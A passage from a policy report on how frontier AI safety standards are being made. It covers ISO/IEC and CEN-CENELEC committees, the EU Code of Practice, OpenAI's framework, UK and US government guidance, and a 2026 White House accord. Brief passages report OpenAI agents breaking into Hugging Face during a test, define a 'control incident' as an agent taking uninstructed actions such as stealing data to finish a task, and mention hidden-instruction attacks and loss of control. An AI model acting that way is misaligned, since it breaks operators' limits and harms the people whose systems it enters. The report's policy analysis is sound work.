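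At a panel in India in February 2026, transcribed in Digital Watch's *Setting the Rules* (2026), Joslyn Barnhart of Google DeepMind said that companies like hers had not invested heavily in standards before but now gave them the utmost priority. Esther Tetruashvily, OpenAI's "AI Standards Lead", said at the same panel that her company had just obtained certification to ISO/IEC 42001. Certification shows that OpenAI uses a standard but does not require the company to help write one. Still, OpenAI is unlikely to stay out of writing standards for long, since it has a dedicated standards lead.

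Better evidence would have to come from the standards bodies. SC 42 records comments on a draft by country, so even someone who saw the comments could not always tell which company wrote them. JTC 21 is more restrictive and makes participants promise to reveal "neither the identity nor the affiliation of other participants". When the observatory asked about this secrecy, the European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) called transparency a key principle and pointed to the same code of conduct that contains the rule. The observatory then complained to the European Ombudsman, who opened an inquiry. A list of experts' employers for each project would mostly answer the question without revealing what anyone said in a meeting.

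### Why frontier labs might stay away

Fees are a serious obstacle for small charities, but frontier labs spend billions on computing and are more constrained by staff time. One of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to become comfortable with the process. An expert who gave SC 42 ten hours a week for three years would work about 1,500 hours, or most of a working year. Few people know how to test a frontier model for biological risks, and a lab would probably rather have them test its next release than write standards.

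The slow timetable makes this a poor use of a lab's time, because a lab could spend three years on a standard whose test methods are obsolete by publication. Roberts and Ziosi found that labs are instead attracted to newer, faster bodies, such as industry groups that publish their own technical reports.

Labs can also sell their products without these standards. Etienne Chaponniere of the chipmaker Qualcomm told the February panel that a telecoms company cannot ship a product that doesn't comply with standards, because its equipment has to work with everyone else's. AI safety standards, by contrast, tend to arrive after the products. Labs' incentives are changing as laws begin to refer to AI standards, and Barnhart gave compliance as the reason for Google DeepMind's new interest.

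Confidentiality may matter too. To show that a proposed test works, a lab might have to tell competitors and experts from many countries about unreleased models or methods that could help an attacker. The interviewees did not give this as a reason, but it could limit what labs contribute even after they join.

### Less capture or less knowledge

The absence of frontier labs could help a safety standard. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standard-setting for years, told the observatory that drafting often begins with an empty page and a call for contributions. Companies then submit their internal policies, and "those who already have a policy can set the frame". Frontier labs have detailed policies, and if they took part in SC 42, they could offer these as a first draft of the rules they would later have to follow. With Gealy leading the study, the first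 outline is more likely to include duties the labs have not accepted.

However, the labs' absence does not make the committees neutral. Large technology companies have people on them, and some have a financial stake in the absent labs. Microsoft holds a large share of OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic. Their influence can also be hard to see. One anonymous expert told the observatory about people from seven countries who voiced very similar opinions and turned out to have the same line manager. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired JTC 21, said that many stakeholders prefer best practice to enforceable requirements. A frontier lab with strict safeguards might be an ally against companies with that preference.

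The lack of expertise matters more for test methods than for management rules. If a draft required testing the public version of a model, whose refusals can hide its abilities, independent evaluators would probably catch the mistake. But they could not easily supply what a lab knows about its unreleased models and how its staff use them.

SC 42's structure is a reasonable way to get that knowledge. Because national bodies cast the votes, a lab employee who helped draft the text would have less formal power than in INCITS, where member organisations vote. The protection is incomplete, since a company with experts in ten national committees can influence ten votes. SC 42 could reduce this risk by requiring experts to tell everyone in the working group who employs them and which clients pay them.

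ISO and IEC's procedure for publicly available specifications is a quicker route that would let the labs keep more control. An outside organisation can write a text and submit it for approval, so an industry group could submit a version of the labs' frameworks. Roberts and Ziosi warn that the procedure brings less scrutiny and a higher risk of corporate capture, and that it is still slow compared with AI development.

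They recommend that bodies like ISO work on "trailing-edge" problems, where good practice is already established, and leave "leading-edge" test methods to faster organisations. For the safety study, that would mean standardising most of the duties in the table above and citing test methods that other organisations can update. This is probably the most workable division, and it would use the scarce experts where they matter most. But it would move some of the most important decisions, such as how hard testers must try to draw out a dangerous ability, to organisations that may have no balance rules or right of appeal. SC 42 could require any body whose methods it cites to publish its members, its funding and its answers to objections.

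## The EU Code of Practice and the route to a European standard

The European Union has gone further than INCITS or ISO/IEC in turning company safety frameworks into common rules. Its AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets duties for developers of the most capable models. A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is about as detailed as a company framework and describes how to meet those duties. But the Code is not a standard, and the Commission has not yet requested one.

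### Three ways to meet the same duties

The Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those "with systemic risk". Under Article 51, regulators presume a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

Article 55 requires developers of these models, whom the Act calls providers, to evaluate their models using standardised protocols that reflect the state of the art, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and attack. Legislators kept these duties broad so that they would not go out of date. According to interface's *The GPAI Code of Practice*, European standards would traditionally supply the detail. None existed for these models, so the Act allows providers to use a code in the meantime.

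| Route | Who writes the text | Legal effect | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code of practice (Article 56) | Experts appointed by the Commission | Providers may rely on it to show compliance until a harmonised standard exists | In use |
| Harmonised standard (Article 40) | CEN and CENELEC, at the Commission's request | Presumption of conformity with the duties it covers | No request yet |
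| Other adequate means (Article 55) | The provider | None in advance; the Commission assesses the provider's case | Open to any provider |

The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a presumption of conformity shifts the burden of proof to public authorities. A company that has signed the Code can use it as evidence but does not get this presumption. Signing can still help in a dispute, because Article 101 requires the Commission to consider commitments under a code when it sets a fine.

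### What changed in 2026

In July 2026, the EU amended the Act through the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The main change delayed the rules for "high-risk" systems, such as AI used in hiring or credit decisions. According to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), the rules for some of these systems will now apply from December 2027, and those for high-risk AI inside regulated products from August 2028. One reason for the delay, according to the amending law, is that standards were late.

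Enforcement for general-purpose models went ahead on 2 August. The Commission's AI Office can now demand documents (Article 91), evaluate a model and require access to it (Article 92), and order a provider to fix a problem or withdraw the model (Article 93). Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about Article 55. But the office has few people to read the answers. Stan (2026) writes in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began.

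### Who wrote the Code and who signed it

The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting. They produced several drafts in nine months and took comments from providers, civil society and other experts. Those responsible for the Safety and Security chapter included Marta Ziosi, Markus Anderljung and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. Ziosi later led the comparison of company frameworks with ISO documents, and Anderljung co-wrote the paper on risk thresholds.

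Nobody outside this group had a vote. The chairs did not need the two-thirds approval that INCITS requires for important decisions, and they did not have to answer every objection in writing. This let them finish quickly and keep provisions that some companies disliked, though companies were free not to sign.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the Code in summer 2025, while xAI accepted only the Safety and Security chapter and Meta refused to sign. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), Meta was concerned that taking part could harm AI innovation in Europe, and argued that the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. The last point has some basis, since the Code generally requires independent evaluators and Article 55 does not mention them. But Meta still has the same legal duties as the signatories, and without the Code it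 must persuade the Commission that its own methods are adequate.

### A safety framework in ten commitments

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the official text. Each signatory writes a framework and gives the AI Office an unredacted copy. Before releasing a model, it identifies the risks, analyses them and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats these steps. It then sends the AI Office a report on the model.

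| Stage | What signatories commit to | What records can show | What remains a judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identification | Assess four named risks and search for others | The assessment covers all four | Whether the search was wide enough |
| Evaluation | Rigorous tests by qualified staff that draw out the model's full abilities | Staff qualifications and time allowed | Whether the methods were "state of the art" |
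| Acceptance | Measurable risk tiers, with a safety margin | The tiers existed before release | Whether the tiers keep risk acceptable |
| Safeguards | Protections that withstand jailbreaks and retraining | The protections were running | Whether they were "sufficiently robust" |
| External assessment | Tests by independent evaluators | The evaluators' report | Whether they had adequate access |
| Incidents | A first report within 2 to 15 days | Dates | How far the model contributed |
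| Updates | A yearly framework review and, for the most capable models, a new report every six months | Dates and lists of changes | Whether a change was material |

In standards terms, the Code is mostly a process standard. Most of its specific numerical requirements concern time and paperwork. For example, a provider must send the AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The Code sets no figure for acceptable risk, and a provider may express its risk estimate with a word such as "moderate".

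Two provisions are more exact. The one on security describes a typical outside attacker as equivalent to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. A test team could imitate such an attacker. The one on responsibility lists arrangements that count as sufficient if they suit the model's risks. For example, the executive who monitors risk must not also run research or product development. Even so, the European Commission later devoted a report to this commitment, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), with a legal analysis and a detailed checklist. A standards committee could use much of that checklist as requirements.

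Signatories' deadlines for reporting incidents depend on the harm: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the breach from a company blog post (Yicai, 2026). The five-day limit would not necessarily have prevented this, because it runs from when the company learns of its model's involvement. A company can publish a post on the second day and report to the AI Office on the fifth.

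### Where the Code went beyond company frameworks

Much of the Code has precedents in company practice. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice*, an Oxford comparison based on a draft of the Code, found relevant passages in at least five companies' documents for most of the safety and security measures. The final text still went further than company practice in several areas, including risk tiers, risk identification and outside testing.

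The risk tiers come from the companies' capability thresholds. The Code adds that tiers must be measurable and that at least one must be above the model's current level. Providers must also explain why their tiers keep risk acceptable and estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier already reached. The safety margin has to allow for weak testing, later improvements to the model and users who get around its safeguards. Anthropic dropped this kind of buffer in 2024. The Code requires only that the margin be "appropriate", so on the biological test described earlier, one company could choose 1 percentage point and another 10.

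For risk identification, the companies supplied threat models for biology and cyberattacks. The Code requires every signatory to assess those risks as well as loss of control and harmful manipulation (the large-scale, strategic distortion of people's beliefs or behaviour). No company framework fully covered all four at the time, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*. Anthropic's policy did not address manipulation, for example, and Meta's left out loss of control. Signatories must also search for other risks to public health, safety, fundamental rights and society. This requirement partly closes the gap that Ziosi and colleagues found between company frameworks and ISO 31000.

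Companies already invited outsiders to test some models but could stop at any time. The Code requires them to use independent evaluators unless the model is about as safe as one already assessed, or they have searched and found no one qualified. Evaluators must get adequate access, including, where appropriate, a version of the model with the fewest safeguards. The Code's guideline is that 20 business days is enough for most evaluations. After release, companies must give some outside researchers free access and normally cannot hold back the researchers' findings for more than 30 business days. These are stronger rights than METR had when it reviewed Anthropic's risk reports. However, the company still chooses the evaluator and could favour a lenient one.

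### How OpenAI rewrote its documents

OpenAI has adapted to these rules with its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which serves as both its framework under Californian law and the public summary of the framework the Code requires. It uses the Code's four risk categories and follows the Code's steps from identifying risks to deciding whether they are acceptable. It also makes the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary responsible for overseeing systemic risk in the EU.

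The document's definition of systemic risk includes the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage or losses, from a single incident. These figures match California's law, whereas the AI Act itself defines systemic risk without a number. OpenAI's new figures are at least 20 times lower for deaths and 100 times lower for damage than those in its Preparedness Framework.

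OpenAI did not lower its capability thresholds to match the figure of 50 deaths. The top cyber tier repeats the Preparedness Framework's Critical threshold almost word for word, including the undefined "many" hardened systems, and the middle biological tier repeats the High threshold. Those thresholds may already be low enough to catch a model that could contribute to 50 deaths, but OpenAI does not explain how they relate to that figure. Staff can use the figure to decide which scenarios to consider, but an auditor cannot use it to determine whether a model has reached a tier.

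METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based mainly on the Code, includes a more measurable cyber tier. A model reaches it by succeeding half the time on challenges that take a median human expert eight hours. An auditor could check this result once there was an agreed set of challenges. METR does not claim that its template is state of the art or that it reduces risk to an acceptable level.

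OpenAI's public text also seems weaker than the Code in a few places. The Code requires tiers for all four named risks, but OpenAI has not worked out any for manipulation, which it considers easier to control by monitoring a model after release. OpenAI says it "may" seek input from outside experts, whereas the Code normally requires external evaluation. OpenAI sees no need for a six-monthly report update if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, but the Code's exception also refers to the model's tendencies and "affordances", such as the tools it can use. A model that gains access to a laboratory robot might pose a new risk even if its underlying capabilities are the same.

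The published version is only a summary. The full version sent to the AI Office may resolve these differences, but customers and researchers cannot check. Even so, the Code has probably made OpenAI's documents more complete, because it requires the company to cover manipulation, which its Preparedness Framework does not track.

### Does "state of the art" keep the Code current?

The Code requires evaluations, elicitation and risk modelling to be at least "state of the art". Its glossary defines best practice as the methods that providers accept as best, and the state of the art as the forefront that "goes beyond best practice". Taken literally, these definitions would require signatories always to be ahead of what they collectively accept, because a new method becomes best practice, and is no longer state of the art, once every provider accepts it.

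Neither the Act nor the Code explains how to decide which methods qualify or who settles a dispute, as Eder, Oueslati and colleagues (2026), in *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management*, point out. Their Oxford memo argues that providers should not settle the matter among themselves. Instead, the wider community of experts should establish the state of the art, for example through peer review and independent reproduction. A method would have to meet three criteria:

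- **Availability:** providers can feasibly use it now.
- **Proportionality:** its benefits justify its burden, with heavier burdens acceptable where risks are high or uncertain.
- **Verifiability:** outsiders can examine the evidence that it works.

The Future Society (2026), a think tank whose staff co-wrote the memo, summarises how this would work. The AI Office would look for gaps in current methods, collect evidence from anyone who had it, and announce when a new method qualified. A panel of scientists would advise on disputed cases. The AI Office would also keep a register of current methods and restrict access to sensitive details.

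The memo is a legal and policy argument, and no one has yet shown that its criteria lead different experts to the same answer. Suppose a developer tests biological uplift with question sets and red teaming, and a critic says that the state of the art is a randomised trial like the one by Hong and colleagues. Such a trial is available, since researchers have run one, and verifiable, since they registered the design in advance. But two competent lawyers could disagree about whether it is proportionate, because trials like this are slow and expensive but the possible harm is enormous.

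A register could settle the matter. If the AI Office required a yearly randomised trial of each provider's most capable model, starting on a stated date, an auditor could check whether each trial had taken place. The EU already does something similar for factories, which must use the "best available techniques" to limit pollution. The Commission publishes conclusions, including emission levels, for each industry, and authorities then have four years to bring permits into line. The period for AI providers would need to be much shorter.

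For now, the phrase "state of the art" is mostly vague. It prevents a provider from defending an obsolete test merely because the test was acceptable when the Code appeared, and providers must record why they chose their methods. But they cannot tell from the phrase in advance what will pass. The ISO/IEC drafting rules would not allow "state of the art" as a requirement on its own, so a committee turning the Code into a standard would need to replace it with named methods.

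### No European standard before about 2030

The Commission had not requested a standard for general-purpose models as of October 2026, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), updated that month. CEN-CENELEC does not appear to have started one either. The Commission says the AI Act standards now in development focus on high-risk systems. CEN-CENELEC could write a voluntary standard on its own initiative, but following it would not give anyone a presumption of conformity.

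The Commission wants to see how the Code works before it asks for a standard. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU’s wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air* that this could leave companies without legal certainty until at least 2030. The delay is defensible, because a standard written in 2025 would have locked in test methods that nobody had yet used under the Act. But it means the Commission interprets the Code, enforces the duties behind it and decides when a standard may replace it.

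A date of 2030 seems realistic given the delays to the high-risk standards. The Commission requested those standards in May 2023 for delivery by April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and a later one in August 2025. In October 2025 they adopted exceptional measures, described in their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), which included having a small group of already active experts finish six of the most delayed drafts. They aimed to have the standards ready by the end of 2026, though this meant fewer people would take part in the last stage of drafting.

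By October 2026 only one had appeared, EN 18286 on quality management. CEN-CENELEC had adopted it in July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act* (2026). It took 41 months from the request to publication. At that pace, a frontier standard that the Commission requested in January 2027 would appear in June 2030. The Commission would then have to review it before citing it in the Official Journal.

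The work could take longer, because tests for dangerous AI abilities are a less familiar subject than quality management. But the drafters could start from the Code, which several leading developers already use, and they would be writing for a small group. The Code's chairs assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would have to meet the systemic-risk duties, although they warned that hundreds of models could soon exceed the compute threshold.

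Adopting an international standard might save time. CEN's agreement with ISO allows this, and European standards bodies prefer to use international texts where possible. However, the Commission found that the aims and definitions in ISO/IEC 42001 did not match the Act's rules on quality management, so it asked for EN 18286. A safety standard from SC 42 could fail for the same reason, particularly if it defined risk as ISO 31000 does, in terms of an organisation's own objectives.

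International standards could be useful in Europe sooner than that, because the Code recognises that signatories may be able to rely on them where they cover its provisions. A provider could use ISO/IEC 42119-8, once published, to support its claim that a red-teaming exercise was rigorous. This would not give the provider a presumption of conformity, but the AI Office could compare the provider's work against a settled method.

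## Guidance from government AI institutes as a source of standards

Standards committees have fair procedures but few members who have tested a frontier model. Government AI institutes could supply some of that experience, because their staff test unreleased models. Frontier developers also know how to test their models, but unlike the institutes, they sell models and have an interest in lenient rules. The British and American institutes both publish guidance that a committee could adapt, and a British government code on AI security has already become a European standard.

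### What the UK institute offers

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government research body that tests frontier models, often before release. On 12 October 2026, it offered in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* to help establish best practice that "could later inform formal technical standards". The previous month, the prime minister had committed the UK in a speech to work towards standards for developing the most capable AI securely and with appropriate transparency.

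AISI sees the most urgent need during development, before a model reaches the public. It argues that AI has advanced faster than several of the practices developers use to manage risk, and that risks now appear earlier. OpenAI's agents, for example, carried out the Hugging Face break-in during a test, so a standard that applied only at release would not have covered it.

AISI does not want to mandate any of these practices. That is sensible, because it depends on companies' goodwill for access to their models, but it leaves developers free to ignore practices they dislike.

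The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) set out what a developer's safety policy could contain, a month after Anthropic published the first framework. Most of the companies that now have frameworks had none then, so the document probably helped shape the structure of the ones they later wrote.

### What ten governments agreed on

AISI also coordinates the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), whose members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. Before the network first met in November 2024, *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) suggested that members work towards consensus on safety frameworks. After a meeting in San Diego in 2025, the network dropped "safety" from its name and concentrated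 on measurement, a narrower subject (UK government, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*).

The network completed its first best-practice document in July 2026. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is for outside evaluators who run existing tests and grade the answers with software. It recommends that they decide why they are testing, define the ability they want to measure, and check that the benchmark measures it. They should also check for saturation and for contamination, which happens when a model has trained on the test questions. If another AI model does the grading, they should compare a representative sample of its grades with human judgements, which would expose error rates like those of MLCommons' AI judge.

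The most useful advice for frontier standards concerns elicitation. Suppose model A scores 60% and model B 50% when both get the same prompt, but A scores 62% and B 75% when testers tune the prompt to each model. The shared prompt gives a fair comparison for a customer who will use both models in the same way. The tuned scores matter more for a capability threshold, because an attacker will keep trying until a prompt works. The network lets the evaluator choose between shared and tuned prompts, and advises recording each change to the prompt and its effect on the results. A frontier standard could require both tuned prompts and these records.

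But the network left out most of what safety frameworks depend on:

- tests of safeguards, including red teaming
- tests of AI agents
- trials of human uplift
- measures of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way
- assessments that need subject experts
- the interpretation of results

An evaluator could follow all the guidance and still not know whether a model had reached Anthropic's lower biological threshold, because finding out would require an uplift trial and a pass mark. The guidance's narrow scope probably helped ten members with different AI policies to agree. They plan to work next on tests of agents, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

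### NIST's drafts

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has written draft guidance on misuse risk, NIST AI 800-1, that is much closer to a company framework. NIST published the first version in July 2024 and the second in January 2025. It asks developers to anticipate how people could misuse a model, plan for that risk, prevent theft of the model, measure the misuse risk, manage it before release, respond to misuse afterwards, and publish information about these steps. The second version added appendices on cyberattacks and on chemical and biological weapons. NIST sets no risk threshold, so developers still decide how much risk is too much.

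In March 2025, NIST also began a pilot project to write "zero drafts" of standards. It collects comments, writes an early text and gives it to a private standards body, whose members can then change anything in it. This process suits American policy, since a 1996 law requires federal agencies to use voluntary consensus standards where practical. It could also save a committee months of work. NIST could, for example, offer a zero draft to the INCITS 594 project.

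In mid-2025, NIST published an outline for one of the first zero drafts, which concerns testing. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) called the outline "a constructive start" but asked for several changes. Its main concern was that NIST would treat very different systems alike. Testers know roughly what can go wrong with a program that looks for pneumonia in X-rays, because its inputs and outputs are limited, but nobody can list in advance everything a general-purpose model might do. The Forum therefore wanted a separate appendix for advanced general-purpose AI. It also wanted NIST to send the draft to SC 42, so that international standards would match.

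The Forum also asked NIST to separate the tests that developers use while building a system from those that show conformity to a standard. The distinction is useful because a developer looking for faults may change a test halfway through after finding something interesting, but an auditor has to give every company the same test.

Two of the Forum's other requests need more caution. It wanted testers to measure marginal risk in many cases, which permits risk creep. It also asked NIST to draw on the Forum's own technical reports for the appendix. Those reports contain knowledge that NIST needs, but frontier developers fund the Forum. If NIST copied the reports, a standards committee would receive an industry text with a government agency's name on it. NIST could reduce this problem by showing where each clause came from and asking AISI or academic researchers to review the text.

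### The US centre and its powers

The part of NIST that works on frontier models is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It was announced in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute and renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. According to *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026), the latest name reflects the federal government's switch from "artificial intelligence" to "super intelligence", a term some experts consider more aspirational than accurate.

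NIST is not a regulator. When the Commerce Department renamed the centre in 2025, it asked the centre to be industry's main contact in government for testing commercial AI, to make voluntary agreements with developers, and to write guidelines. Stronger measures have come from elsewhere in government. In June 2026 the Trump administration in effect limited Anthropic's release of its Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6. Americans for Responsible Innovation calls this a "de facto frontier AI licensing scheme" in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*.

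An executive order that month, EO 14409, also gave a central role to the National Security Agency (NSA). Security agencies write a classified benchmark for cyber abilities, and the NSA's director decides which models meet its threshold. Participating developers are then asked to give the government access for up to 30 days before the first release to trusted partners. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that one official both sets the standard and applies it, and that no outsider can catch mistakes. A classified threshold cannot become a consensus standard, because the public could not read or comment on it.

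CAISI's most recent contribution is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), written by NIST, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). It lists ten voluntary practices for companies that train or evaluate AI agents. The practices cover the stage of development that worries AISI, and some would need little rewriting to become formal standards.

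| Practice | What an auditor could check |
|---|---|
| Limit agents' network access to an approved list "where possible", and monitor any access | The network settings, once drafters say when a list is not possible |
| Run drills for incidents | Dates and records, once drafters say how often |
| Set severity scores for incidents | That a scale exists, but not that it is a sensible one |
| Follow good engineering practices | Very little |

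The agencies also define a "control incident", which would help with reporting rules. It occurs when an agent takes "significant uninstructed actions" that break limits its operator has set. An agent stealing data to finish its task faster would count, but not one stealing the same data because an attacker hid an instruction in a web page, since someone told it to do so. The word "significant" would cause the same problem here as in Anthropic's biological threshold. The agencies leave a common severity scale to future work, so for now two companies could record the same event differently.

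### How a UK code became a European standard

The UK has already turned one piece of government AI guidance into a formal standard through ETSI, a European standards body for telecommunications and digital technology. Companies can join ETSI directly, but not ISO.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| May to August 2024 | The UK government publishes a draft code on the cyber security of AI and takes comments |
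| January 2025 | It publishes the final code, which is voluntary |
| April 2025 | ETSI publishes a technical specification based on the code, TS 104 223 |
| January 2026 | ETSI announces a full European standard, EN 304 223, after national standards bodies approve it |

The whole process took about 20 months, compared with the three years ISO considers usual. The British drafters had made ETSI's work easier by writing the code in the "shall" and "should" wording of a standard. ETSI kept the code's structure of 13 principles. Publishing a technical specification first gave companies something to use while the national bodies considered the full standard.

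However, the code covers an easier subject than frontier risk. It deals with protecting AI systems from attacks such as theft, poisoned training data and hidden instructions, and much of it extends ordinary security practice, like controlling access and keeping records of software components. The ETSI standard could supply the clauses on protecting a model's weights, but not the thresholds for dangerous capabilities, because its drafters did not have to decide questions such as how much help with a biological weapon is too much.

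An earlier British code shows how such a text can become law. In October 2018 the government published a code for the security of internet-connected consumer products, such as cameras and smart speakers. ETSI turned it into a specification in February 2019 and a European standard in June 2020. In April 2024 three of the code's main requirements became compulsory in the UK, including a ban on universal default passwords. By then, five and a half years after the code was published, manufacturers had a detailed standard and testers knew how to apply it.

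### Who should set the levels

AISI and NIST both avoid deciding how much risk is acceptable. In the autumn of 2026, several groups argued that governments should decide this. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in the UK's arrangements, beginning with the lack of defined acceptable harms and risk thresholds. It concludes that such decisions "must ultimately rest with Government, accountable to Parliament".

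A more detailed American proposal appeared in November. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), which names no author, would have NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies set hazard levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Each level would require specific safeguards, which federal examiners working inside the companies would check. The proposal bases this scale on the Energy Department's categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

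Neither comparison is exact. The Energy Department sorts nuclear facilities largely by the amount of radioactive material they hold. If a building has half the limit for one material and 60% of the limit for another, the fractions add up to 1.1, which is over 1, so the building moves into the higher category. There is no comparable physical measurement of a model's ability to help an attacker. The biosafety levels are closer to AI because they rely on expert judgement. But the CDC's manual is advisory, and laboratories use their own risk assessments to choose a level, which is roughly what AI developers do now.

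The agencies would have to publish the levels within six months. NIST took about that long to get from the first draft of its misuse guidance to the second, and that guidance contains no levels. A well-tested scale would take longer than six months, but a provisional one might be ready in time if the agencies started from the companies' thresholds and replaced the vague words.

ARI would also give government the final say. It accepts that developers have deep technical expertise and should advise, but argues that "those who might benefit from weak oversight cannot write the rules that bind them". As evidence, ARI says the top three developers have all weakened or sidestepped their own safety promises in the past two years. In a September letter, ARI joined a coalition that included Consumer Reports and FAR.AI in asking the Senate for binding standards set by government (ARI, 2026).

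Developers favour a larger role for private bodies. OpenAI's blueprint for federal legislation relies on private assessors. In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, Rubio-Licht (2026) reports that leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed an industry body to test models before release. Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed the idea in a July essay and modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private body that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers, but a government commission has to approve most of its rules. If Congress copied that requirement, developers could draft the rules, but the government would have final approval over most of them.

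*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills in Congress that divide these jobs differently. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would have government staff test models inside the companies against government standards. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release but rely on independent verification organisations to check the models. The FRONTIER Act would also use such organisations, but without binding federal safety standards. Senator Maria Cantwell, the leading Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, has also proposed a federal role in testing (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026).

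| Proposal | Who sets the safety standards | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| ARI | Government, advised by developers and others | Government at first, approved private firms later |
| November framework | Federal agencies | Federal examiners inside companies |
| SAFE AI Act | Government | Government evaluators inside companies |
| FRONTIER Act | No binding federal standards | Independent verification organisations |

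Under the SAFE AI Act, most measures would take effect after 18 months. That is half the time an ISO standard usually takes, but long enough for several generations of models to appear. If a committee finished a test method in that time, the regulator might not have to write its own.

### Expertise, access and political control

Officials know less than developers about how models work and how to draw out their abilities, which is the usual objection to government standards. The gap is smaller for weapons, because specialists in government laboratories can judge whether a harmless task is a fair substitute for part of a weapons programme, and they can discuss the reasons in secret. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) say in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI has also recruited strong technical staff despite paying less than companies do, but they warn the institute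 against overstretching those staff. Writing standards would take many hours of the staff's time.

Private assessors could do some of the checking. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI help define what assessors must be able to do, and that the UK's national accreditation service then certify firms against those requirements. They say the British AI assurance industry provides 12,500 jobs. But ARI says that no independent private market exists yet and that government must begin the checking itself. Both may be right, since most existing firms probably check ordinary business software, not frontier models.

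An assessor paid by a developer also has a reason to be lenient. To avoid this, the Federation of American Scientists proposes using research centres that the US government already funds, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, whose agreements restrict outside work. That seems the best arrangement for classified tests, though it would add a step before release.

Access is a greater weakness for the UK. AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model, and most of the leading developers are American or Chinese. In September 2026 the White House asked American companies to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had reviewed them, and AISI regained access only after 17 days. OpenAI launched Astra 27 days after its first warning about the model, so a similar interruption could remove more than half of the testing time. The Commons committee wants statutory powers of access. A British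 law might work on companies that want to sell in the UK, but it could not easily override a request from their own government.

The same episode shows the risk of relying on one government's text. Officials can rewrite guidance when priorities change, and the US centre has had three names in three years. Governments also buy AI and want their own companies to succeed, so they are not neutral about strict rules. Giving a draft to a standards body early would limit a single government's control over it. Now that ETSI has adopted the AI security code, the British government cannot change the European standard alone, whereas a new administration could revise a hazard scale that belonged to federal agencies.

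## The White House accord and the limits set by competition law

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on how developers should control and audit their frontier models. Unlike the proposals for government hazard levels, the accord leaves each company to write its own rules. The signatories also promised to meet regularly to set standards and best practices for AI safety. Competitors who meet to set rules for their own products must consider antitrust law (competition law in Europe). Earlier that month, Anthropic's chief executive had asked for permission to coordinate more closely than the law may allow.

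### What the six companies signed

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the signatories as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, NVIDIA and SpaceX's xAI. These are half of the twelve companies whose frameworks METR compared. Microsoft and Amazon, which also have frameworks, did not sign, and neither did Mistral or any Chinese developer.

The document has two pages, one of them for signatures, and calls for four layers of control.

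| Layer | What each company should have | What a standard would need to add |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitoring of a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks | Thresholds, tests and the safeguards that follow |
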